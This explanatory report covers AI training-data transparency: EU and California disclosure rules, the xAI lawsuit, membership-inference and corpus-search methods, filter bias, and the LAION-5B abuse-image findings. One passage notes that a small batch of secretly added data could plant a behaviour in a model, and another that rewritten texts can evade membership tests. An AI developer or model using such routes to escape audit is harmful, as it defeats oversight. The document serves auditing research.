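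The larger companies began to publish summaries as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office's powers began. When enforcement started, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It reported that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI's summary for Grok described no measures against child sexual abuse material in its section on illegal content. None of the summaries mentioned data sources involved in current lawsuits. The lab's page *GPAI Training Transparency* gives a later count of 80 summaries and still lists vagueness and incompleteness among the main problems.

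OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, covers Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission requires an update when new training data makes one necessary. However, another round of fine-tuning on the same types of data could change the assistant's behavior without changing anything in such a general description.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor joined informal talks with the office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients. The office can then evaluate a model itself, demand corrections or impose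 fines. This may well lead more companies to publish summaries, but the office checks whether providers have filled in the form properly, not whether particular works were in the training data.

### xAI's suit against California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general around the time AB 2013 took effect. It claims that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation in breach of the Fifth, and is too vague. The company counts the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets as trade secrets. In its complaint, which SoylentNews quotes, it argues that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset xAI was using, OpenAI "would almost certainly acquire that dataset".

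xAI also argues that the law "indirectly attempts to influence the viewpoints espoused by xAI's models" by targeting their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal was not persuaded. In the passages quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, he finds nothing in the statute that suggests such an aim, and notes that the phrase xAI cited about biased data came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, not from a legislator.

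On 4 March 2026 Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement against the company while the case continued. He considered the disclosures likely to be commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than other speech. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, but found that xAI had not shown specifically that its own were. He also rejected the claim that consumers have no use for the information. His example was a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it. That information has more to do with a model's knowledge than with its values.

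xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California now argues, Popular AI reports, that the summaries help people to compare systems and to judge where their biases might come from. That may be true of a detailed summary, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it with the ones OpenAI and Anthropic posted. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, who filed a brief on California's side, liken the disclosure to an ingredient label. But a food label lists ingredients in order of weight, and AB 2013 requires nothing similar for datasets. They have a stronger point about the stakes, which is that a win for xAI would give other companies a way to attack every state law on AI transparency.

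The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The appeal concerns only the temporary relief, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the main case in the meantime, but developers still have to publish their summaries.

### What a list of sources leaves out

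*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even a complete list of a dataset's sources would tell people little about why the data is there or how they could contest it. For example, companies don't disclose how their crawlers choose which pages to collect, and research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Orr, who interviewed dataset creators with Kate Crawford for *The social construction of datasets* (2024), describes their work as improvised and full of judgement calls, and says that documentation later presents it as an orderly sequence of steps.

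Olmo 3 supports much of his argument. Its developers discarded most of the web documents they started with. Another team could start from the same documents, keep a very different selection and publish the same list of sources. Both teams could say they had selected for "high quality". Nobody could guess what sort of writing Olmo 3's quality classifier favoured without knowing which examples of good text the developers had given it.

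Blankvoort and colleagues accept that the European template has significant shortcomings, but call the summary "our best chance" for now to see what leading models learn from. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, an older statement to a US advisory panel, similarly argues that minimal information about sources cannot support full accountability but is necessary for other forms of regulation. This argument is strongest for copyright, where one domain name may be enough for a publisher to start asking questions. It is weaker for values, because an inspector with only a domain name doesn't know what the developer kept from the site or how often the model was trained on it.

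Orr's objection also needs some adjustment here, because he is mainly concerned with holding companies to account. A model learns the same thing from filtered text whatever the developer's reason for filtering it, so someone trying to predict its values needs the filtering rules and the final proportions more than the reasons behind them. Developers could already publish the rules and proportions on the European form, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that every section has room for voluntary information. SpeakLeash, the project behind the Polish model Bielik, used one of these spaces to explain that its data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian.

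## Learning about withheld data from the model itself

A source omitted from a developer's published summary may still leave traces in the model. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, so an unusually high probability for a passage is some evidence that the developer used it. Membership inference uses this effect to judge from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. An outsider can also let the model generate text freely and look for passages copied from its sources, or ask the developer to prove what it trained on.

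### Scoring a suspected text

Suppose an outsider suspects that a developer trained a model on a book of financial advice, which contains the sentence "Never gamble your pension away". The outsider runs the sentence through the model and records the probability of each token given the ones before it. These numbers are invented:

| Token | Never | gamble | your | pension | away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
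| Probability | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Multiplying them gives the likelihood of the sentence, 0.00001. Longer texts nearly always have lower likelihoods, so auditors usually convert this figure to perplexity, which adjusts for the number of tokens *n*:

perplexity = likelihood^(−1/*n*) = 0.00001^(−1/5) = 10

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity on a text is stronger evidence that the text was in the training data.

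Another score, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of only the least likely K percent of tokens. The idea is that unfamiliar text tends to contain a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. If K is 40, the tokens used here are "Never" and "gamble", and the score is (ln 0.01 + ln 0.05) / 2, or about −3.8. A score closer to zero is stronger evidence that the text was in the training data.

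Low perplexity alone is weak evidence that a model trained on a sentence. "Thank you for your patience" might have a perplexity of 4 because people write it all the time. One solution is to compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the suspected text. Suppose the model has a perplexity of 10 on the pension sentence and 4 on "Thank you for your patience", while the reference model has 20 and 4. Only the pension sentence is more predictable than expected. Its average log-probability is higher under the model than under the reference model by ln 20 − ln 10, or 0.69, while the difference for the other sentence is zero. Good reference models are hard to find because developers who collect web text independently still end up with much of the same material.

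The outsider also needs a threshold. Suppose they score 99 similar sentences that the developer cannot have used, perhaps from the same author's unpublished drafts, and 4 of them show a difference of 0.69 or more. The p-value is (1 + 4) / (99 + 1), or 0.05, so the outsider would flag the sentence if they tolerate a 5 percent false positive rate, but not if they tolerate only 1 percent. Real audits use much longer passages because five tokens carry very little information.

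These methods all require token probabilities, which many commercial chat services do not provide for text a user supplies. Researchers mostly test the methods on open models whose training data they can check.

### Why early results were overstated

Researchers often report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member (a text the model trained on) scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Several early papers reported AUCs above 0.7 for language models, but their members and non-members often came from different periods. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, the members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members from pages dated 2023 or later.

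Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much this matters by building classifiers that never queried a foundation model. One classified WikiMIA passages only by which words appeared in them. It found 94.7 percent of the members while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the non-members. The best published method, which did query a model, found 43.2 percent at the same false positive rate.

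Das and colleagues beat the published results on all eight test sets they tried, including some whose makers had worked to remove such differences. Even in a set that compared scientific preprints from February and March 2023, the March preprints were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a file name associated with a conference deadline. The published methods may have detected real traces of training, but these tests could not show whether they did.

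A fairer test needs members and non-members from the same source and period. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) used the Pythia models, whose public training corpus, the Pile, has a held-out portion. They tried five methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and AUC stayed below 0.6 in every domain except computer code. On Wikipedia, the best method reached 0.579 with the largest model. When they replaced the non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, the same method reached 0.796. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) similarly concluded that Min-K% had been distinguishing texts by when they were written rather than by whether the model had trained on them.

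Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results. First, developers usually train on most documents about once, which leaves little trace. The methods worked better on models that had made more passes over the same data. Second, non-members often share text with members. In Wikipedia articles the models had never trained on, over 30 percent of seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in the training data.

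The methods might have been too weak, so *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested one that uses much more compute to train many reference models for comparison. It could detect membership, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, with models of up to 1 billion parameters. An outsider could hardly afford to do the same for a leading commercial model. Better methods help somewhat, but much of the difficulty probably comes from how little a single document changes a large model.

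### What the 2026 methods claim

Some newer work still tries to improve the score for a single passage. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, start from the problem of the polite sentence, which is predictable whether or not the model trained on it. Their score for each token is:

score = loss − λ × entropy

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its predictions over all possible tokens, and λ is a weight fixed at 0.5. A low score suggests membership. A fairly high probability for the actual token is stronger evidence of membership when the model's predictions were widely spread than when the token is part of a stock phrase. The method is named after free energy in physics, which has the same form, but the argument for the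 formula is statistical. The simplest version of the argument assumes that members and non-members have the same average entropy, and that differences in loss and entropy tend to rise and fall together.

The score averaged an AUC of 0.696 on WikiMIA, against 0.679 for the best rival, but Das and colleagues could separate that test set using the words alone. On the benchmark from Duan and colleagues, which avoids the date problem, the average was 0.600, and code raised it considerably. With the 12-billion-parameter model, AUC was 0.865 for code and only 0.551 for general web pages. The method found 10.4 percent of those web pages at a 5 percent false-positive rate, which is about twice what guessing would achieve but still too low to say much about any one page.

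Pooling evidence looks more promising. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when an auditor tests multiple documents together. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) develops a procedure for both single documents and collections. It divides each document into chunks, computes several scores per chunk and combines them using weights learned from documents that the auditor already knows were or were not in the training data. It then merges the chunks' results so that a few strong ones can count heavily, and compares the merged result with those from documents known to be outside the training data to get a p-value.

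For scientific papers in the Pile, the procedure found 15.6 percent of members at a 1 percent false-positive rate, compared with 4.2 percent for perplexity and 3.8 percent for Min-K%. But if a developer had trained on 100 of 1,000 papers, the auditor would correctly flag about 16 of them and wrongly flag 9 others, so over a third of the accusations would be false.

Niu and colleagues therefore add a rule that aims to keep false accusations below 10 percent of the list on average. This makes the list short. When half the papers in a collection were members, the list included fewer than 10 percent of them. Showing that a developer used some of a publisher's papers is much easier than showing which ones. A separate test of whether the collection as a whole differed from known non-members gave a positive result about 75 percent of the time with 30 papers and every time with 100.

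Fine-tuning data was easier to detect in one case. When a model had been trained for two passes on 89,732 medical questions and answers, the procedure found 53.5 percent of the members at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Niu and colleagues suggest that repeated training leaves stronger traces, which fits the earlier results. But the procedure found only 15.2 percent of the members in a set of synthetic articles after ten passes, so the type of text and the training setup must matter too.

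The error guarantees depend on exchangeability, a demanding condition which roughly means that the known non-members must be interchangeable with the suspected documents that the developer did not use. When Niu and colleagues put more long answers in the medical comparison set, the share of false accusations exceeded 10 percent in collections with few members. They suggest using texts published after a model's release as non-members and older public texts as likely members. This risks bringing back the date problem, though they warn that differences in topic, time or source can affect the scores.

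Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*. Web text contains random strings such as shortened links, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes (short codes that a program computes from a file). An auditor can generate new strings of exactly the same kind. If the model did not train on the document containing a real string, that string should be no more predictable than the invented ones, and its rank among them should be random. The researchers compared each real string with 127 invented ones and tested whether the ranks of 100 real strings departed from chance.

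Using a p-value threshold of 0.01, they correctly flagged all 31 combinations in which the model had trained on the dataset, and none of the 7 in which it had not. Seven tests are weak evidence, since a method with a 10 percent false positive rate would pass all of them almost half the time. The better reason to trust the method is that the strings are known to be random. However, the auditor has to imitate them exactly, and Rossi and colleagues got false positives when the invented strings used the wrong letter case.

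The method suits code and technical forums, where such strings are common. A collection of letters from unhappy employees is unlikely to contain 100 hashes. Rossi and colleagues also made substitutes by changing the numbers in school mathematics problems, but nobody can do the same for advice about leaving a job, because its words did not come from a known random process.

### What models write without a prompt

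An outsider who has no particular text to test for can give a model an empty prompt and see what it writes. A pretrained model learns to imitate its corpus, so its output should resemble common types of training data. Several open models begin by writing exam-style arithmetic or coding questions and answers, which are rare on ordinary web pages. This suggests that their developers mixed instruction data into training before the official fine-tuning stage, as the Olmo 3 team says it did.

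The absence of such text shows much less. Some models whose developers openly describe this kind of mixture produce ordinary source code or a guide to building a birdhouse instead. The single most likely text can also be unusual, just as the most common surname in a country may belong to very few of its people. Thousands of random samples would be more representative, and drawing them is one of the few ways an outsider might estimate the proportions of a corpus. But post-training changes what a model writes, and outsiders often have access only to the finished assistant.

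Models also sometimes reproduce training text word for word. Researchers typically test for this by entering the start of a known passage and checking whether the model continues it exactly. They have recovered contact details, software code and long extracts from popular books this way, or by prompting a model until it departs from its usual style. A long, distinctive passage is stronger evidence than a membership score that the text was in the training data, since a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. The passage still does not identify the source, because the developer might have collected it from a quotation or an unauthorised copy.

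Memorised text is a poor sample of the corpus because models memorise repeated text far more readily. Software licences, religious texts and famous novels appear on many websites, and a developer may repeat the pages it considers best, as the Olmo 3 team did. If a corpus has 50,000 different forum posts urging people to keep secure jobs and one much-copied speech about following one's dreams, the model might recite the speech and none of the posts, although the posts could easily have more influence on its advice. Developers also train assistants to avoid reciting text, so a refusal to continue a passage is weak evidence that the corpus lacked it.

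### Proving what a model trained on

A developer could instead help an outsider verify its account of the data, using a procedure that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call a "proof of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer first commits to its dataset, for instance by handing over a hash that would stop matching if anyone altered a file. It also commits to the random seed that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data, and saves checkpoints (copies of the model) during training.

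A verifier later receives the data, code and checkpoints. They can repeat selected stretches of training and check that each leads to the next checkpoint, allowing for small differences between machines. Models also temporarily fit recent data more closely, so if the developer claims to have trained on certain documents just before a checkpoint, those documents should be unusually predictable to the model at that checkpoint. Duan and colleagues similarly found that membership inference worked noticeably better on data from the most recent training steps.

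The developer has to store many checkpoints, and the verifier has to pay to repeat some of the training. Repeating all of it would cost as much as the original run, so in practice the verifier would repeat only a sample. If the developer secretly added data to one of 1,000 stretches of training, a verifier who repeated ten at random would have a 99 percent chance of missing it. This is a serious gap because a small batch could be enough to plant a behaviour. The developer can keep the data from the public but still has to trust the verifier with it.

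Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for that trust. They let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, so a developer could show that a committed dataset produced a particular model without letting anyone read the data. Generating these proofs is currently very slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) reported that proving each training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters, and the smaller Olmo 3 model has 700 times as many.

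Even a perfect proof would not show where the developer got the data, whether the developer described it fairly, or which values the model learned. If the developer started from someone else's model, the proof would also need to cover that model's training. In an audit of values, a proof would be most useful alongside direct inspection. An auditor reading files in a secure room normally has to take the developer's word that it trained on those files, and a proof could confirm this.

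### From membership to values

Membership inference tests only whether a text the auditor already has was in the training data. In the earlier example, an outsider with copies of some of the 450 answers recommending secure jobs might confirm that the developer used them. They would not learn about the 150 other answers on the same choice, so they could not calculate that 75 percent of the answers recommended secure jobs.

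Testing equal numbers of texts from each side would not reliably fix this, because some texts are easier to detect. Suppose a developer trained on 1,000 essays in favour of caution and 1,000 in favour of risk, but the cautious essays were easier to detect because websites had copied them more widely. If a method detected 150 of the cautious essays and 50 of the others, a balanced corpus would appear to favour caution by three to one. An auditor could correct for this by measuring the detection rate on each side, but that requires texts of both kinds that the developer is known to have trained on.

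Paraphrasing a text also changes its membership score much more than it changes the values the text conveys. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in a training passage with a random one, the methods often rated the passage as less likely to be training data than text the model had never seen. Someone could rewrite a thousand essays in favour of caution so that the test missed them but their message stayed the same. A positive result also doesn't show what the model learned from a text, since later training may have taught it to argue the opposite.

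Auditors probably have the best chance of identifying fine-tuning data that is already public. Many developers build assistants from published sets of example conversations, which are small enough to read. If the original model is also public, an auditor can compare it with the fine-tuned one on a suspected set, as Niu and colleagues did with the medical answers. After a positive result, the auditor knows which examples are worth reading, but not whether the developer used all of them or mixed in others.

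## Searching and counting a very large corpus

Someone with access to the corpus does not have to infer its contents from the model, but still cannot read it all. A corpus of 500 billion tokens contains about 375 billion words, assuming 0.75 words per token. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 2,850 years to read it. A language model would be much quicker, and one pass would cost $50,000 at an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens.

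Current corpora can be far larger. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

| Corpus | Tokens | One person reading | One pass at $0.10 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 500 billion | 2,850 years | $50,000 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 33,800 years | $593,000 |
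| K2-Horizon pretraining | 22 trillion | 125,000 years | $2.2 million |

Ten cents per million tokens is a realistic price, since OpenAI charges that for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, when customers submit text in batches. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Flash at $0.22 outside peak hours, which would bring the cost for K2-Horizon to $4.8 million. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Astra costs $5, which would bring the total to $110 million.

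These figures cover only the corpus text. To label each of Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents with GPT-5.6 Luna, an auditor would also pay for the instructions sent with each document and the label returned. At 200 tokens of instructions and 10 tokens of label per document, that adds about $100,000. The auditor would have to pay the full cost again after every change to the instructions. It makes more sense to start with counts and searches, which cost little to repeat, and use the language model only on samples.

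### How an index answers a query

*What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) describes WIMBD, a set of tools for counting and searching, and applies it to ten corpora. To count something, the software divides a corpus among many processors and adds up their counts. One machine with 224 processors was enough to analyse more than 35 terabytes.

Software can count items such as the pages from each website directly, because the list of websites fits in the machine's memory. A list of every ten-word sequence would not fit, so the software turns each sequence into a hash and counts the hashes in a table of fixed size. Two sequences occasionally get the same hash, which makes some counts slightly wrong, but a larger table makes this rarer.

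Counting this way means going through the whole corpus for every new question. An index built in advance avoids this. WIMBD uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, much like the index at the back of a book. To find documents that mention both "pension" and "ruin", the program compares the lists for those two words instead of searching every document.

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index for exact phrases of any length, called a suffix array. Take a tiny corpus, "keep the job or quit the job". The program considers the text from each word to the end, and sorts these seven pieces into dictionary order:

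| Row | Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | job |
| 2 | 3 | job or quit the job |
| 3 | 1 | keep the job or quit the job |
| 4 | 4 | or quit the job |
| 5 | 5 | quit the job |
| 6 | 6 | the job |
| 7 | 2 | the job or quit the job |

The program stores only the numbers in the middle column, since it can look up the words in the corpus. All the places where a phrase occurs are now in neighbouring rows. To find "the job", the program checks the middle row. The phrase must come later, so the program ignores the rows before that one. It keeps halving the remaining rows until it finds the first and last matches, rows 6 and 7, so the phrase occurs twice.

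The method is fast because each step halves the number of rows left to search. In a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, finding each end of the matching rows takes about 43 steps, whether the phrase is common or rare. The researchers built indexes for four public corpora that total about 5 trillion tokens. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for 5 trillion tokens, but it can stay on disk during a search, and the search needs no graphics processors. Users can also retrieve documents that match a combination of phrases, such as "quit" or "resign" together with "mortgage".

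*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that uses this index to search the training data for wording from a model's answer. It covers all the training stages, from pretraining to post-training, for the open OLMo models it supports. A search takes an average of 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes how the tool finds passages of an answer in the corpus. The tool splits the answer into tokens. From the start of each word, it looks for the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the corpus. It adjusts the ends so that no match stops mid-word, then drops any match contained in a longer one. The user sees the remaining passages highlighted, with the documents that contain them.

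In the review's example, the model's answer is a short biography of Celine Dion, and one match is "performing at a young age and gained". That phrase could come from the biography of almost any singer, so a match shows only where the model could have learned the wording.

### What exact matching misses

A search for "quit your job" also matches "don't quit your job", and it misses "hand in your notice", the same advice in Portuguese, and a story about a woman who leaves a dull office and never regrets it. The count is therefore weak evidence of which view prevails. To determine that, someone has to classify the passages.

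A search can miss instances of a phrase that differ only in capitalization or punctuation. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts set phrases in two public corpora. The index treats capital and small letters as different, so the researchers looked up each phrase both ways. For phrases with an apostrophe, they also looked up the straight and curly forms, then added the results. They searched a preference dataset too, counting phrases in both the better and the worse response in each pair. These counts show that a phrase is present but not whether training encouraged it.

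Rates per million tokens depend on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. The index behind those counts gives 383 billion tokens for the Pile, while Elazar and colleagues count 286 billion with a different tokeniser. For the same number of occurrences, the rate is about a third higher with the second total.

Tests on computer code show that exact matching fails quickly when someone rewrites a text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tried OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On passages of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because the new names broke each passage into short pieces that many other documents also contained. Paraphrased advice probably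 causes similar trouble, since almost any of its words can change.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Little of the output matched the training data word for word. Of the tokens that did, 86 percent were in the model's reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and only about 1 percent in its decision. The decision's small share is not very surprising, since a decision may be only a word or two long. The low overall overlap matters more, because it means that searching for identical passages mostly fails to find the text from which the model learned to make moral judgements.

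Some newer tools match text less strictly. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches corpora of trillions of tokens for phrases with similar meanings, even if they differ in length. It might well match "quit your job" with "leave your current position". A tool that compares phrases would still have difficulty finding the story about the office, because no single phrase in it contains the advice.

### A first inspection

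Counting and searching take fewer resources than reading, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible from counts before opening any documents. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) builds this into the rules for an AI agent that audits the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a web corpus. Requests for totals, lists of common websites and figures for each web crawl don't count against the agent's budget, but every document it reads does.

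An inspector should first establish where the text came from and when it was collected, partly to confirm that it is the text the model trained on. Public versions of the GPT-2 and LLaMA corpora, for example, are not exactly what those models trained on. The collection date also matters because text collected before an event cannot contain opinions about it.

Machine-written text comes from a model and a prompt instead of a website, so an inspector would learn nothing about it from a list of websites. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's training tokens are synthetic, and some of that text is designed to demonstrate behaviours such as planning and weighing alternatives. K2-Horizon's developers also released the code that generated the text, which an inspector could read to see what the generating models were asked to write.

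When documents have web addresses, the next step is to measure how much of the corpus each domain supplied. Elazar and colleagues found that the largest contributor to C4, a web corpus of about 154 billion tokens, was nytimes.com by number of pages and patents.google.com by number of tokens. Each supplied less than 0.05 percent. The ten largest domains together make up less than half a percent of C4, so judging its outlook from them would ignore nearly all of it. Other corpora are more concentrated. One server for scientific papers supplied over 12 percent of RedPajama, and the image host of the online shop platform Shopify supplied about 6 percent of LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions.

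Counting the text in each language gives a rough idea of which societies' writing the model was trained on. The count can easily be wrong if the software assigns one language to each page, because a Slovak page may have English menus and advertisements. For this reason, the Slovak audit's agent can check a document's language line by line.

To find duplicates, Elazar and colleagues hashed the full text of each document and looked for matching hashes. Of the Pile's 211 million documents, 139 million had at least one exact copy, largely because its developers chose to repeat some sources. About half of the documents in RedPajama and LAION-2B-en were also duplicates. In OSCAR, another web corpus, a notice telling visitors to register before logging in appeared 1.8 million times, more than any other duplicate.

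An inspector interested in values should count without copies to estimate how many writers held a view, and with copies to forecast what the model will learn. If 300 websites carry the same column on the virtues of a steady salary, it represents one person's opinion, but the model trains on it 300 times.

Hashing misses near-duplicates that differ by a single character, but counting documents by length can reveal them. The number of documents should change smoothly from one length to the next, and a spike usually means that a program generated or cut a batch of them. Nearly 1 percent of the Pile's documents were mathematics exercises cut to exactly 8,194 characters. C4 has no exact duplicates, but spikes in its document lengths revealed many near-identical pages from a telephone lookup site, each with a different number. Pages like these can dominate a count. The most common ten-token sequences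 in C4 include ten question marks in a row, which occur about 9 million times.

Elazar and colleagues estimated that mC4-en, the largest corpus they studied, contained 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. They also read 100 random matches of each kind to see how many were real. In RedPajama, 94 of the 100 phone number matches were real, but in LAION-2B-en only 7 were. A search pattern that works well on one corpus can fail on another, so inspectors need to check a sample of its matches in each corpus.

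They also looked for the questions from 82 published tests, since a model that has trained on a test may do well by remembering it. Fifteen of the tests had at least 5 percent of their questions in one or more of four corpora, and RedPajama contained every question from COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning. The same search would be worth running for any questionnaire an auditor plans to use to measure a model's values.

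Questions about attitudes are harder to turn into a search. An automatic classifier found toxic language in 1 to 16.5 percent of documents, depending on the corpus, while a taxonomy of toxic language gave a range of 0.01 to 16.6 percent. The lowest figures differ by a factor of 100, so the result depends heavily on what the inspector counts as toxic.

### The text that filters removed

All these counts describe the text that a developer kept, and the rules for choosing it can shift the balance of views.

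Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 accounts by people who left secure jobs, half of them glad and half regretful. The regretful accounts are newspaper columns and the glad ones are personal blogs. A quality filter that favours professional writing keeps 40 percent of the columns and 10 percent of the blogs, or 200 regretful accounts and 50 glad ones. The filter has raised the share of regretful accounts from 50 percent to 80 percent, although nobody intended it to favour caution.

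An auditor who sees only the 250 remaining accounts has the right figure for predicting what the model will learn. But they would probably conclude that people who leave secure jobs usually regret it, or at least that most such accounts on the web express regret. The 750 rejected accounts would show that the filter produced the imbalance and that a different filter could undo it.

In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues looked for real effects of this kind. They identified website owners' social roles and locations from the pages where the owners describe themselves, then compared the scores that common quality and English-language filters gave their sites. The scores differed by role and region, and depended heavily on the text each quality filter used as its model of good writing. A filter could give higher scores to writing about subjects such as news and media, and so favor the people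 who write about them. The method only covers people who describe themselves on a website, so it leaves out many others whom filters might affect.

In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues tested a quality filter of the type used for GPT-3 on articles from American school newspapers and found that it favoured those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Lucy and colleagues cite work showing that a common filter for captioned images excluded data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

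Blocklists are cruder than quality filters. The developers of C4 discarded every page that contained a word from a list of terms they considered obscene or offensive. Dodge and colleagues, who studied C4 in 2021, found that this disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. They also built a full-text index of C4, according to *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), a paper on corpus search, but searching the finished corpus cannot find the missing pages. If a blocklist removes many pages by gay writers because they contain words that also appear in pornography, a larger share of the remaining text about gay people will be by writers who are not gay. The number of hostile passages might even fall, because the blocklist also removes abuse.

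To study rejected text, an auditor needs the original crawl and the filtering code. Some open corpora allow this because Common Crawl is public and anyone can rerun the published filters on it. Developers who don't release their data could more simply keep a random sample of the documents each rule rejected. Ten thousand documents per rule would take up very little space and would help auditors answer questions they couldn't answer by searching the final corpus.

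### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The best-known discovery in an open dataset came from very exact matching, when Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, examined LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. LAION-5B, from a German non-profit, lists the web addresses and captions of 5.8 billion images. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

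Thiel compared hashes of the images with hashes of known abuse images. Some of these hashes match only identical files, while others also match altered copies. He then used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates, which outside organisations verified. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'* (2024) reports more than 3,000 suspected instances. LAION (2024) reports that Thiel validated 1,008 working links.

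That is about one link in 5.8 million. Someone looking at random images would have needed to see around 17 million for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Thiel's search succeeded because he had the dataset and a list of what to look for. LAION had filtered for this material before publication and missed it. A company that scrapes the same web with similar filters could easily have the same images in a private dataset, where no outsider would find them. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that many generative AI projects had been "effectively rushed to market".

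LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023 and asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a reporter only a day before publication, although the researchers had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, since earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the links before the news drew attention to them.

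Two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, then supplied LAION with about 16 million hashes of known child sexual abuse material. LAION had computed hashes of the linked images in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare the two sets without its staff opening any images. LAION found 2,236 matches, including Thiel's 1,008. Many of the other links were probably dead. On 30 August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions. Users must state their affiliation to get it.

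LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on links to abuse material known to its partners. The figure excludes images that nobody has reported, because a list of hashes cannot match them. As a precaution, LAION also removed about 65 million entries that both an image classifier and a caption search had flagged, or roughly 29,000 for each of the 2,236 links. LAION says that removing such a small share makes no significant difference to the dataset, but its account does not cover whose pictures were removed.

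LAION urged people who already had the old dataset to switch to the new version or use it to clean their copies, but it could not make them do so. Models trained on the old links also remained in use, and Thiel's report includes recommendations for altering them.

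## Measuring the values and viewpoints in pretraining text

Thiel and LAION could search for abuse images by comparing hashes with a list of known files, but nobody has such a list for values. To estimate how much of a corpus favours secure jobs, an inspector has to choose categories, draw a sample of documents, have people or a model label them, and check how often the labels are right. Choices at any of these steps can change the result considerably.

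### Choosing the categories

Many researchers borrow their categories of values from psychology. Moral foundations theory traces moral judgements to five kinds of intuition: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Schwartz's theory of human values has ten categories, including security, achievement, tradition and self-direction. *MoVa* (2025), a paper on classifying values in text, covers both theories and several labelled datasets for training or testing classifiers. One of these datasets, ValueNet, has 21,374 short scenarios, each labelled with one of ten values.

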